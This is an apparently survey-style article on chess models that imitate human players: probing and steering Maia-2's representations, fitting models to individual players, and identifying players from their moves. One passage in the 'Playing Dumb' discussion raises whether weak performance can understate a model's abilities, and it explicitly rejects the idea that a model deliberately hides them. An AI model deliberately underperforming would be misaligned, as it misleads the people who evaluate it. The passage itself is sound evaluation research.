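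Sampling works reasonably well for giving weaker players an even game, but strong players need an opponent that uses search guided by a human model. Allie's sampling version was roughly a match for players below 2100. A designer could also weaken a bot that always plays the model's top choice by giving it a lower rating as an input. It would then win about half its games, but it would make a different mix of errors from its opponents. With any of these methods, only games against people can confirm that the bot plays at the right strength.

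To copy human errors faithfully, a bot should sample at temperature 1 without search. A lower temperature makes scattered errors too rare and errors that many players share too common, while search removes errors of both kinds. Even at temperature 1, the copy is only as good as the model's probabilities. A sampling bot that imitates players above about 2400 loses far too often, so it must make some errors that these players would not.

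## What changes inside a model told to play like a weaker player

Suppose a bishop attacks an undefended knight. Maia-2 might predict that a player rated below 1100 will overlook the threat and that a player rated above 2000 will move the knight. The network's internal state might contain less information about the threat when the rating is low. Or it might contain that information at every rating, but the information might have less influence on the predicted move when the rating is low.

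*Playing Dumb*, by Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, tests whether telling a model to play like a weaker player changes the knowledge it encodes (knowledge encoding) or how that knowledge affects its moves (knowledge externalization). "Knowledge" here means facts about the position that a researcher can recover from the network's internal state. The results favour a change in externalization, at least for simple facts about the board.

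### A million blunders that a higher rating corrects

Maia-2 suits this question because researchers can change the rating while keeping the position and the network's weights fixed. Jiao and colleagues gave both players the same rating and ran each position through all 11 rating categories. They found 2.28 million transitional positions, where the model's top choice changes from a worse move to the best one as the rating rises, and kept the 1,147,280 in which the move predicted at the lowest rating was a blunder.

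They also defined 172 concepts that a program can check exactly from the board, without search or human judgement.

| Kind of concept | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threats on a single square | 128 | The enemy piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders |
| King and queen safety | 4 | The player can capture the enemy queen |
| Forks and pins | 17 | A knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once (a fork) |
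| Structure and possible captures | 23 | The player has two bishops |

In 93.6% of the chosen positions, the low-rating prediction failed to deal with at least one of these concepts that the high-rating prediction handled.

Selecting positions this way makes the contrast clear but narrows the result. In the selected positions, Maia-2 is always wrong in the lowest rating category and always right in the highest, so the data leaves out positions that it gets wrong at every rating or right at every rating. The 172 concepts also describe only the current board, so a mistake that loses to an attack four moves later may involve none of them.

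### Reading concepts from the network's state

As Maia-2 processes a position, each of its two attention blocks produces activations, which Jiao and colleagues averaged into a list of 1,024 numbers. A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read a fact from such a list. It computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

where z is the list of activations, w holds a weight for each of them, b is a constant, and p̂ is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts only w and b, using positions with known answers, while the network stays fixed. If the probe is accurate on new positions, the activations contain the fact in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

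The team trained a separate probe for every combination of concept, block and rating category, or 3,784 in all. Half of the positions for each probe contained the concept, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy averaged 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. It was nearly the same at every rating. The standard deviation of a concept's accuracy across ratings averaged only 0.57 percentage points.

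Probes also worked at ratings they were not trained on. Those trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate on activations from the lowest. The activations therefore change a little with the rating but encode these facts in much the same way.

This is good evidence that Maia-2 does not lose basic facts about the board at low ratings, but some of that stability is likely given its design. The convolutional layers process the board before the rating has any effect, and each attention block adds its output to the existing features instead of replacing them. The same test would be more demanding for Maia-3, which receives the ratings with the 64 squares at its first layer.

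In earlier probes of Maia-2, however, Tang and colleagues could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation from the activations after the attention blocks more accurately at higher ratings. The probes detected simple facts, such as whether a player had two bishops or could capture the queen, equally well at every rating. The 172 concepts are closer to these simple facts than to an overall evaluation. Maia-2 may therefore represent threats as reliably at a low rating as at a high one, but represent who is winning less accurately.

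A probe also cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, warn that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers ignore. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from networks that count objects in images. Probes could read the count from the final layer's activations for the objects, but replacing those activations no longer affected the network's answer. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change something inside the network and see whether its output changes.

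### Retraining only the last layer

Maia-2's last layer turns the 1,024 numbers into a score for each move. It contains 8.2% of the model's parameters and does not receive the rating. Jiao and colleagues retrained only this layer to choose the best move, so the activations that the probes had used as input stayed the same.

A separate last layer was trained for each of the 71 concepts that had at least 500 suitable positions. In a suitable position, the best move acts on the concept, for example by defending a threatened piece, while the move predicted for the lowest rating does not and is a blunder. The table shows how often the model's top choice was the best move in positions held back from training. Its middle columns give the results of a second intervention, which amplifies features inside the network.

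| Rating given to Maia-2 | Original | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The original model's 14.4% depends on how the positions were chosen and does not measure how often weak players find good moves. Maia-2 gets all of these positions wrong when given a rating below 1100, so all of its successes in the first row come from the 1100–1199 category.

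Retraining removed most of the difference between ratings. At the ratings where the original model had not yet settled on the best move, the share of blunders fell from 52.5% to 8.0%.

When the team trained the new layer only on activations from the highest rating, it still chose the best move in 80.0% of positions in the lowest band, so what it learned from the high-rating activations also worked on the low-rating ones. The team ran this test because the layer's earlier training included activations from all the ratings, and it might have learned a separate correction for each.

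Jiao and colleagues argue that a linear layer can only reweight what the activations already contain, so the information needed for the better move must have been there at low ratings. That is right, but the retrained layer is a kind of probe, with the best move as the label. It shows that a suitable layer can extract the best move, but the original Maia-2 may not have already singled out that move at a low rating.

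### What the new layers learned

When the team tested each layer on positions for concepts other than its own, accuracy was on average lower than the original model's in every rating band from 1200 up. If retraining had simply made the model stronger at chess, each layer should have helped with those positions too. The team takes this as evidence that each layer restores the use of a particular concept.

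A simpler explanation is that each layer learned a habit. For a layer trained on threats to a piece on f3, the best move in every training position dealt with that threat, so the layer could do well by always moving or defending the piece. This habit would help little with other concepts, which fits the result. It would also fail when the player should ignore the threat and give checkmate, but the layer's own test positions included no such cases.

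The probe results are compatible with the layers having learned either to judge when a threat matters or just a habit of acting on it, since even a habit depends on information about the threat. Testing the layers on ordinary positions, including some where acting on the concept is a mistake, would show how far they had learned to make that judgment.

### Amplifying features inside the network

The second intervention changes the activations and leaves the last layer as it was. A single activation seldom corresponds to a single recognisable idea, so Jiao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild a list of activations from a few features at a time, drawn from a large dictionary. Theirs had 16,384 features for 1,024 activations. Its training minimises

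$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_0$$

where x is the original list, x̂ is the reconstruction, h holds the strength of each feature, and ‖h‖₀ is the number of features in use. The constant λ sets the penalty for using more features. Because only a few are active at once, each is more likely to correspond to something a person can recognise.

For each concept, the team ranked the features by how well they separated positions with the concept from positions without it. They multiplied the strengths of up to 20 top features by a factor of 2 to 20 and put the result back into Maia-2's second attention block. They chose the number of features and the factor using training positions.

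In the lowest band, best-move accuracy rose from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the gain. The probes' average accuracy changed by 0.86 percentage points, within the one-point margin that the team counted as practically no change.

This is more direct evidence about whether the model uses these features than the retrained layers provide, because Maia-2's original last layer still chooses the move. Strengthening the features associated with a threat makes the model deal with the threat more often. Barez and colleagues caution that such an intervention can affect several features at once, so its success is evidence that the features influence the move but does not fully explain how.

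The features that best indicate a concept may also differ from those that most influence the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in a language model. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those that the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing features from this overlap changed up to 27% of the answers, while removing features that only the probe relied on changed about 6%. Jiao and colleagues ranked features by how well they indicated a concept, so a different choice of features might have recovered more good moves.

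In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) had earlier used a similar method to change a chess model's overall strength. He trained networks on the written moves of 16 million Lichess games without giving them the players' ratings. Probes on the larger network distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network, so the trained network had learned to estimate skill from the moves.

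Karvonen then added a "skill vector", a direction that separates strong players' games from weak players' games, to the network's activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the network's win rate against Stockfish's lowest level from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, the win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that random moves may resemble weak play, so the network predicts more weak play to follow. If so, this network, like Maia-2 at a low rating, was capable of better moves than it was playing.

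### Where the rating takes effect

The last layer is the same for every rating, so the original difference must arise earlier, in the attention blocks, even though retraining the last layer corrects many moves. Jiao and colleagues also make this point, and they do not claim to have located the mechanism.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) provides some evidence from Maia-3. Each of the model's eight layers has 16 attention heads, which are separate attention operations that run side by side. Litman removed the heads one at a time, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much a given move's score changed. Litman then averaged the heads' layer numbers, giving more weight to heads whose removal changed the score more, to get the typical depth at which attention contributes to that move.

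This depth increased with the rating for every type of move Litman measured. The increase was largest for knight forks of the king and queen, at 0.88 of a layer, and more than half of it came between ratings of 700 and 1100. The depth also increased for blunders, even though they became less probable, so the model's growing confidence in good moves cannot explain the pattern.

For knight forks, one head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two heads in later layers, which seem to follow knight moves, contributed four to eight times as much at 2500 as at 700. This partly fits the account in *Playing Dumb*, since the early computation stays in place and a higher rating adds processing. But the later heads might also compute facts about forks that are missing at low ratings, which would be a difference in encoding. Probing each layer of Maia-3 for those facts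 at several ratings would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Weak networks, human novices and simulated students

Maia-2 learned from games by players of all strengths. To predict strong players' moves, its layers had to represent threats that weak players often miss, and the same layers process the board when the model is given a low rating. A network trained only on weak players' games might not learn to represent those threats as well. Running the same probes on the original Maia networks for 1100 and 1900 would test this.

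Human novices may differ from Maia-2 in the same way. In *Expertise-dependent mental representation in chess* (2026), Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues asked 51 players to sort 15 diagrams by tactical theme. Experts grouped forks with forks and pins with pins, and intermediate players did much the same. The novices' groups were less coherent, and one group combined a fork with a pin. This suggests that novices have a weaker grasp of the concepts themselves, although the study included only 19 novices and did not test whether they could find a fork during a game.

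*The geometry of expertise* reports that weaker players tend to keep playing in the same area of the board, possibly because they have difficulty shifting their attention away from the last move. Such a player could understand forks and still miss one on the other side of the board. Human players may therefore be weak both because they lack knowledge and because they fail to use what they know, and studying Maia-2 cannot show how much each contributes.

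This matters for anyone who builds a simulated student to find out what real students know. Jiao and colleagues point out that a model can reproduce a novice's mistakes without having the novice's gaps in knowledge, so matching the mistakes is not enough. A tutoring program, by contrast, should keep its expert knowledge and adapt its explanations to the learner.

They also conclude that poor performance under one set of instructions may understate a model's abilities, so people who test AI models should vary the instructions and try limited interventions such as retraining the last layer. But their experiments do not show that language models imitate novices in the same way as Maia-2, or that a model is deliberately hiding its abilities when it performs badly. Maia-2 predicts weak moves at low ratings because its training rewarded accurate predictions of weak players' moves.

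## Fitting a model to one player

A model given only a player's rating makes the same prediction for everyone with that rating. An individual model, trained further on one person's games, can do better only if players of the same strength differ in consistent ways. In *Learning Personalized Models of Human Behavior in Chess* (2021, final version 2022), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues showed that these differences are large enough to improve predictions considerably, at least for people who play a great deal. They had expected the differences to be too slight to help much.

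### One network per player

The team took blitz games from Lichess and chose players whose ratings were fairly stable and averaged between 1000 and 2000. The main test covered 400 players with at least 20,000 games each. Smaller groups of 40 players had fewer games. The team used a separate set of 96 players to choose the training recipe.

The method is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing network on new and narrower data. Each player got a separate copy of an original Maia network, trained on 80% of that player's games. The recipe was as follows:

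- Start from a population model, in this case the Maia network for 1900.
- Update every layer, because freezing any of them lowered accuracy.
- Use a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.0001, and cut it tenfold after 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 steps.
- Stop after 30,000 steps, which took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

The learning rate mattered a good deal. For the most active of the 96 players, accuracy was 59.3% at a rate of 0.0001, 58.0% at 0.00001 and 56.5% at 0.001.

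The rating band of the starting network hardly mattered. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had expected the 1500 network to be the best start for a player rated 1500, but the 1900 network worked as well. Thousands of games probably contain enough evidence of a player's strength to correct for the starting network's rating band. Starting from random weights, however, lowered accuracy significantly. Each original Maia network was trained on 12 million games, far more than any individual has played.

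### How many games fine-tuning needs

Each group in the table is named for the minimum number of games its members had played. Except in the smallest group, the training sets were much smaller than that minimum, probably because it includes games that the team later filtered out or set aside for testing.

| Group | Median games used in training | Nearest Maia | Individual model | Change in points |
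|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,176 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 2,432 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5,081 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 7,587 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 10,292 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 13,116 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

Fine-tuning made predictions worse for players in the smallest group, probably because of overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training examples that do not recur in new ones. For example, if a player once retreated a bishop while distracted, a network trained on that position enough times will learn to predict the retreat as if it were the player's habit.

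This could easily happen because the network saw the same positions many times. Training used about 250 positions per step, or 7.5 million in all. At roughly 40 usable positions per game, a typical player in the smallest group supplied about 47,000 positions, so the network saw each one around 160 times. For a player in the largest group, it saw each position about 14 times.

The fine-tuning recipe may also be partly responsible for the 3-point loss. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tuned it on players with at least 10,000 games, and a lower learning rate or a shorter run might have suited the smallest group better. The result therefore shows that this recipe fails with about 1,000 games, but other ways of fine-tuning might work.

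### What the extra accuracy consists of

The individual models were more accurate than the nearest Maia for every one of the 400 main players, by about 4.2 points on average. Memorised openings cannot explain this, because the tests left out the first 10 plies and the advantage lasted throughout the game. By ply 30, only 0.02% of positions had occurred in the player's training games. The individual models were also more accurate at every level of move quality, so they captured some of each player's characteristic mistakes as well as their good moves.

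A general improvement in the network cannot explain the gain either, because the model that best predicted a player's moves, out of the 400 individual models, was usually that player's own. This also makes it possible to identify people from their games.

The early version of the study reports a larger gain, of 10 percentage points, but the largest gain in its table is 5.2. The team doesn't explain the discrepancy, but may have confused percentage points with relative change. A rise from 52.8% to 58.0% is a relative increase of almost 10%, though the average relative increase over the 400 players is closer to 8%. A blog post by Microsoft, where one of the researchers worked, was corrected in July 2021 and now gives a gain of "over 4%" for players with at least 10,000 games.

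For very active players, fitting a model to the individual raises accuracy by 4 or 5 percentage points, about as much as correcting an 800-point error in the rating. Predicting 1100-rated players with the 1900 network instead of the 1100 network lowers accuracy by a little over 4 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the skill figures come from the 2020 test sets, which pool several speeds of game and many more players.

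This also suggests that weak play is at least partly predictable. Some of what looks random across a rating band must be consistent within individuals, since otherwise a player's past games would not help predict new ones. The accuracy of the individual models depended very little on the player's rating, so this holds for players near 1100 as well as those near 1900.

Preliminary attempts to fit models to grandmasters did not produce the same gains. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that the strongest players mostly choose near-optimal moves, which ordinary engines predict better than networks trained on human games. The starting network may also have been part of the problem, because it had been trained on games by players far below grandmaster strength.

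### Borrowing from similar players

Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take about 1,000 hours. *Learning to Imitate with Less*, published in a journal in 2026, introduced Maia4All for players with fewer games. Maia4All represents each player with a player embedding, a list of 128 numbers that replaces the rating vector in Maia-2. The procedure has three steps.

1. Learn embeddings for prototypes, who are players with long records. The team took the 100 most active Blitz players of 2023 in each of Maia-2's 11 rating categories. Each prototype's embedding started as the vector for that player's category. Training then adjusted all 1,100 embeddings together with the network's shared weights.
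2. Match the new player to the prototypes. A second network learns to tell which prototype made a given set of moves. Given a new player's moves, it outputs a probability for each prototype, and a weighted average of the closest prototypes' embeddings becomes the new player's starting embedding.
3. Refine that embedding on the new player's own games, with the shared weights frozen.

If w_j is the weight of prototype j and e_j is that prototype's embedding, the starting point for a new player u is

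$$e_u = \sum_j w_j\, e_j$$

The last step adjusts e_u to minimise the usual cross-entropy loss on the player's moves. It changes only 128 numbers, so it can overfit much less than training a whole network would. Recognising a similar player comes first because it is easier than predicting moves.

The test used 110 players who were not prototypes, ten from each rating category. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by perplexity in brackets.

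| Model | 20 games | 50 games | 200 games | 500 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest original Maia | 51.3% (5.45) | 51.3% (5.45) | 51.3% (5.45) | 51.3% (5.45) |
| Maia-2, rating only | 51.5% (4.53) | 51.5% (4.53) | 51.5% (4.53) | 51.5% (4.53) |
| Maia-2 with a fitted embedding, no prototypes | 51.9% (4.50) | 51.9% (4.50) | 52.0% (4.49) | 52.0% (4.49) |
| Maia4All, starting from the rating | 52.5% (4.42) | 52.8% (4.37) | 53.0% (4.32) | 53.1% (4.31) |
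| Maia4All, starting from prototypes | 53.2% (4.30) | 53.3% (4.27) | 53.5% (4.24) | 53.7% (4.23) |

With 20 games, Maia4All was 1.8 percentage points more accurate than Maia-2. Fitting an embedding to Maia-2 without the prototype stage gained only about half a point, however many games were available. The averaged prototype embeddings from the matching step gave 51.7% accuracy, barely better than Maia-2, so most of the gain came from refining them in the last step.

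Adding more games helped only slowly, and even with 2,500 games, perplexity fell only to 4.19. An embedding can express only the kinds of difference that the fixed shared weights respond to. When the team trained those weights too, accuracy fell from 53.2% to 53.0% with 20 games but rose from 53.7% to 54.0% with 500. Full fine-tuning has the same trade-off, since training more weights requires more data.

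The paper describes Maia4All as 250 times more data-efficient than fine-tuning, because it gained about as much from 20 games as fine-tuning did in the 5,000-game group. But a typical player in that group had only 2,432 games in the training set, which reduces the ratio to about 120. For the same reason, the team could have included full fine-tuning in its test with 2,500 games. It left fine-tuning out because it said the method needed 5,000.

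Some of the gain over Maia-2 may also come from adapting the network to faster games rather than to individual players. The published Maia-2 learned from Rapid games, while the prototypes used for training and the test players all played Blitz. A useful control would train Maia-2 on the same Blitz games, with ratings as the only information about the players. The test players were also very active, and the team shortened their records to imitate newcomers. Real newcomers may play less consistently, and their style may change as they learn.

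The team also tried the procedure on writing, with a language model in place of Maia-2 and 100 prolific authors from Project Gutenberg as prototypes. Given 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of a new author's text, starting from matched prototypes improved predictions for 22 of 30 authors, but the average improvement was small.

### Separating style from strength

Maia4All's embeddings represent strength and style together. In a plot of new players' starting embeddings, weak and strong players formed clusters at opposite ends of a line. Combining the two isn't a drawback for predicting moves, but it makes it hard to tell whether two players have similar embeddings because they play alike or because they are equally strong.

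*Matilda* tries to keep the two apart by leaving strength to a frozen Maia-3. Matilda's own network, which adjusts Maia-3's predictions using Stockfish's evaluations where these exist, also takes a player embedding of 32 numbers. To the score of each likely move m, it adds an adjustment δ:

$$\text{new score}(m) = \text{Maia-3 score}(m) + \delta(m)$$

If Maia-3 gives two moves the same probability and a player's embedding adds 0.2 to the score of one, that move becomes 1.22 times as likely as the other. All adjustments are zero before training, so the embedding only has to learn how the player differs from the prediction for their rating.

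To check the separation, the paper tried to predict players' average ratings from their embeddings with a linear model. The embeddings accounted for 12% of the variation in rating among players rated 1000 to 2500 and 16% among those above 2500. The paper attributes the higher figure to Maia-3's ratings becoming unreliable above 2600, which leaves the embeddings to represent some differences in strength. The separation is therefore good but incomplete, and a linear model could miss strength that the embeddings represent nonlinearly.

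The next table shows how much each part of Matilda lowered the loss on Blitz and Rapid games combined. The middle column compares Matilda without player embeddings to Maia-3, and the last column shows the further reduction from adding the embeddings.

| Rating | Matilda without embeddings | Adding player embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.9% | 1.5% |
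| 3000 and above | 21.9% | 1.1% |

Knowing a strong player's identity improves predictions much less than search does. For players rated above 3000, search and retraining lowered perplexity from about 3.21 to 2.48, and adding player embeddings lowered it only to 2.46. The embeddings raised accuracy from 68.2% to 68.4%. The paper concludes that style is a preference among reasonable moves, which would change the moves' probabilities more often than it changes the top choice.

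The embeddings helped most in the opening and, among types of move, with castling and quiet pawn moves. Much of what they represent may therefore be a player's choice of openings, which the 2022 tests had mostly excluded. The benefit disappeared when players had less than 10 seconds left. Individual embeddings brought no improvement for about 38% of players.

Knowing which player was moving appeared to improve predictions more for weaker players. The paper froze the rest of the model and fitted new embeddings for 3,922 players rated 1000 to 2500. This reduced the loss by 1.1% on average, from 0.3% for players just below 2500 to 1.4% for those rated 1000 to 1250. Weaker players might differ more from one another because they consider a wider range of moves playable.

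A further experiment casts some doubt on that explanation. For players who were not in any of the training data, an embedding fitted to 10 moves made predictions worse. Fitting to about 60 moves, or roughly two games, made no difference, and fitting to 500 lowered the loss by 0.9%. But the average embedding of other players in the same 250-point rating range lowered it by 0.8% without using any of the new player's moves. Most of the apparent benefit of knowing the player's identity may therefore come from a correction that suits everyone in the range, needed because Matilda learned its style embeddings from players rated above 2500. Starting from these averages also weakened the separation, since the embeddings then accounted for 48% of the variation in rating.

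Even the 1.1% reduction is small compared with Maia4All's. Maia4All's perplexities imply that 20 games lowered the loss by about 3.5% relative to Maia-2. Matilda's embeddings are smaller, and its shared weights were not retrained for club players. Maia-3 is also a much better starting model than Maia-2, and it receives the game's recent moves, which may already reveal some of a player's habits and leave less for an embedding to add.

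### A separate network for each grandmaster

In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) returned to full fine-tuning for the players on whom it had failed. They started from Karvonen's larger network, which receives only the written moves of a game, and trained ten copies, each on the games of one leading grandmaster, such as Magnus Carlsen or Hikaru Nakamura. They had between about 1,200 and 11,000 games per player and set aside a fifth for testing. They counted only the grandmaster's own moves towards the loss, so that the copy would not also learn the opponents' habits.

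Before this training, the network matched 46.3% of the ten players' moves on average. The copies, called experts, matched 48.3% of their own grandmasters' moves. Experts trained on other grandmasters matched 46.6% of the same moves, so most of the 2-point gain came from learning the individual's play rather than grandmaster play in general.

The gains varied widely between players. The expert for Anish Giri gained 4.7 points, while the one for Alireza Firouzja gained almost nothing. The expert for Maxime Vachier-Lagrave was slightly less accurate on his moves than the other experts (46.5% compared with 46.6%), although the paper describes the advantage as consistent across all ten players. Each expert's advantage in assigning probabilities was largest in the opening but remained positive later in the game.

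Individual fine-tuning can therefore work for grandmasters, but these gains are modest and start from a weak network. In Matilda's tests, which used different games, Maia-3 matched about 61% of moves by players rated above 3000. A weak network fine-tuned on a grandmaster's games could easily predict that player's moves less well than a strong population model.

Frisoni and colleagues then combined five of the experts into one model. They averaged some of the experts' weights and kept the rest separate. At each layer, a small network called a router scores every expert based on the game so far, and the two with the highest scores process the next move. The model may draw mainly on the Carlsen and Nakamura experts in one position and on a different pair in another.

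Combining the experts is meant to produce stronger and more varied play. Against Stockfish's weakest level, the original network scored 54%, the ten experts between 58% and 66%, and the combined model about 69%. The combined model also outscored similar models whose experts had trained on random mixtures of the same grandmasters' games, which suggests that keeping each grandmaster's games together helped. However, none of these networks is as strong as a grandmaster, and the experts lost between 13% and 22% of their games by making an illegal move.

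The router chooses experts without being given a player to imitate, so the combined model does not imitate anyone in particular. Someone who wants to imitate one grandmaster can use that player's expert alone.

### Whether chess experts believe in style

Former world champion Anatoly Karpov once claimed to have no style, and some players believe that style disappears as play approaches perfection. Frisoni and colleagues surveyed 50 people about this. Most were participants in a university tournament in Bologna in September 2025, and the rest were arbiters and other experts.

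Of these respondents, 92% said that playing style exists and 80% agreed that professionals can be recognised by their moves. Fewer (61%) agreed that even a modern elite grandmaster has a dominant style, and 26% were neutral. The features that respondents most often considered distinctive were a preference for attack or defence (88%), the handling of risk (68%) and the choice of openings (60%).

They agreed much less when asked to apply these ideas by labelling the ten grandmasters as attacking, positional, defensive or creative. Agreement was high on only four players, and an average of 19% of respondents could not assign a label. Vachier-Lagrave was one of the four, and most respondents called him an attacking player, yet his expert showed no advantage in predicting his moves. That expert may have had too few games to learn from, but evidently a model cannot always use a style that people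 recognise.

The survey recorded respondents' beliefs without testing whether they could identify a player from an anonymous game. The better evidence that players have individual styles is that models predict a player's new moves more accurately after training on that player's old ones. The common labels for style may be too coarse to describe what the models learn.

### Which method suits how much data

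No study has compared all these methods on the same players, so the boundaries in this table are approximate. They refer only to games available for training.

| Games by the player | Method | Benefit found |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2 | Population model with the player's rating | None from the player's own moves |
| 2 to 20 | Small embedding on a frozen model, as in Matilda | Loss lower by up to about 1% |
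| 20 to 500 | Maia4All with shared weights frozen | 1.8 to 2.2 points over Maia-2 |
| 500 to 5,000 | Maia4All with shared weights updated | 2.5 points over Maia-2 at 500 games |
| More than 5,000 | Fine-tuning of the whole network | 2.8 to 5.2 points over the nearest Maia |

The boundary is at 5,000 games because of the results above and below it. With about 2,500 games, Maia4All was more than 2.5 points ahead of the nearest original Maia, while full fine-tuning gained only 1.8 points with a similar number. Fine-tuning gained 2.8 points with about 5,000 games and kept improving with more games. Fine-tuning also requires a separate copy of the network for each player, while an embedding adds only 32 or 128 numbers per player. This difference matters for a website with millions of users.

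For players rated above about 2800, search evaluations improve predictions far more than a personal embedding does, so they should be added first. For everyone else, the choice of population model can matter as much as personalisation. Maia-3 is 5.5 points more accurate than the original Maia networks on the common Blitz set, a larger gain than fine-tuning produced even for players with more than 40,000 games.

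## Identifying a player from moves, and what that means for privacy

A model that predicts one person's moves better than other people's can also help to identify that person. One can run many players' models on a set of anonymous games and see which model predicts the moves best. This is a form of behavioral stylometry, which means identifying people from their decisions alone. It could link a player's secret account to a public one. A player could prevent this more easily if the identification relied on their openings than if it relied on their whole way of playing, which is much harder to change.

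### Finding the model that fits best

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues tried to identify players from their moves in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2022), the final version of their fine-tuning study. They ran all 400 of their individual models on a sample of one player's games and guessed that the games belonged to the player whose model predicted the most moves correctly. Random guessing would be right 0.25% of the time.

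| Games | All moves | Without the first 10 plies | After ply 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

Late moves identify players much less well, and not only because there are fewer of them. The moves after ply 30 in 100 games were enough to identify 55% of players, while the moves after ply 10 in just 30 games were enough to identify 81%. If the average game lasts 75 plies, the first set contains about 2,200 moves by the player and the second about 1,000, so the moves between plies 10 and 30 must be especially revealing.

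The size of a player's errors is very little help in identifying the player. A simple baseline classifier, trained on the centipawns each player lost at each move, picked the right player at most 1.4% of the time.

### Identifying players from blunders alone

McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified players with 98.3% accuracy from all moves and 98.9% from blunders alone. Blunders can therefore identify a player about as well as a much larger set of moves. The researchers suggest that mistakes are the most distinctive moves, but the difference is only two or three players in 400, and the accuracy on all moves left little room for improvement.

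The number of blunders is less clear. The paper's definition is almost exactly the 10-point one used here, and it equates such a drop with going from an equal position to 1.7 pawns behind. It reports that roughly 35% of moves are blunders, which seems too high. Even if each blunder lost only 170 centipawns and every other move was perfect, players would lose about 60 centipawns per move on average. Dziwniel and Lu found that same average for players with plenty of time, and their figure includes many small errors. They studied different players, so the comparison is rough, but either the true share of blunders is lower or the test used a looser threshold than the paper states.

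The blunder test also seems to include opening moves, because the paper compares its result with the one for whole games. A player who uses the same dubious opening in dozens of games may repeat the same blunder each time.

### How many moves it should take

An individual model is only about 5 percentage points more accurate on its own player than on other people. To explain how such a small advantage can identify someone, McIlroy-Young and colleagues work out how many moves are enough. They assume that every model predicts other people's moves with accuracy p, which is at least 0.5, and its own player's moves with accuracy p(1 + ε). They also treat each prediction as independent of the others. With n players, the right model wins with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of moves m satisfies

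$$m > \frac{24}{\varepsilon^2}\left[\ln n + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right]$$

The proof sets a threshold halfway between the two expected scores, at pm(1 + ε/2) correct predictions. The right model wins if it scores above the threshold and all the others score below it. Chernoff bounds, which limit how far a sum of independent random events is likely to stray from its average, give two results:

- The right model falls short with a probability below e^(−ε²m/16).
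- Any particular wrong model reaches the threshold with a probability below e^(−ε²m/24).

The chances of failure for all n models add up to less than n·e^(−ε²m/24). Requiring this bound to be less than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

The paper's example has 400 players, with an accuracy of 0.55 on a model's own player and 0.5 on others, so ε is 0.1. For a 90% chance of success, δ is also 0.1, and the bound is 2,400 × (ln 400 + ln 10), or about 19,900 moves. The paper prints ln(100) instead of ln(10), which would give about 25,400 and contradict the paper's statement that the answer is below 20,000.

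In practice, far fewer moves were enough. A hundred games, or roughly 3,000 to 4,000 of a player's moves, were enough to identify 95% to 98% of players. The bound is conservative because it guarantees success under its assumptions. A normal approximation gives a more realistic estimate. After m moves, the right model's expected lead over any one rival is 0.05m, with a standard deviation of about 0.71√m. Keeping the total risk from 399 rivals below 10% requires an expected lead of about 3.5 standard deviations, which takes about 2,400 moves.

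Real players do not fit the assumptions exactly. Some play much like other people and take more moves to identify, while others can be identified from fewer. The advantage also seems to shrink late in the game, since about 2,200 moves after ply 30 were enough to identify only 55% of players.

### Turning games into vectors

Running every model on every set of games becomes impractical with thousands of players, and each model needs thousands of games for training. An earlier method from the same team, published in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2021), avoids both problems. The method uses one network for all players and does not predict moves.

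The network receives the board before and after each of the player's moves in a game. Convolutional layers turn each move into a list of numbers, and a transformer combines these lists into a game vector of 512 numbers. The player vector is the average of a player's game vectors. Training makes game vectors from the same player more similar and those from different players less similar.

The team took the loss from speaker verification, the task of checking whether a recording contains a particular person's voice. Each training batch contains 20 games by each of 40 players. For a game g by player j, the network compares the game vector y_g with the average vector c_k of every player k in the batch:

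$$S_{g,k} = w\cos(y_g, c_k) + b, \qquad L(y_g) = -S_{g,j} + \log\sum_{k=1}^{40} e^{S_{g,k}}$$

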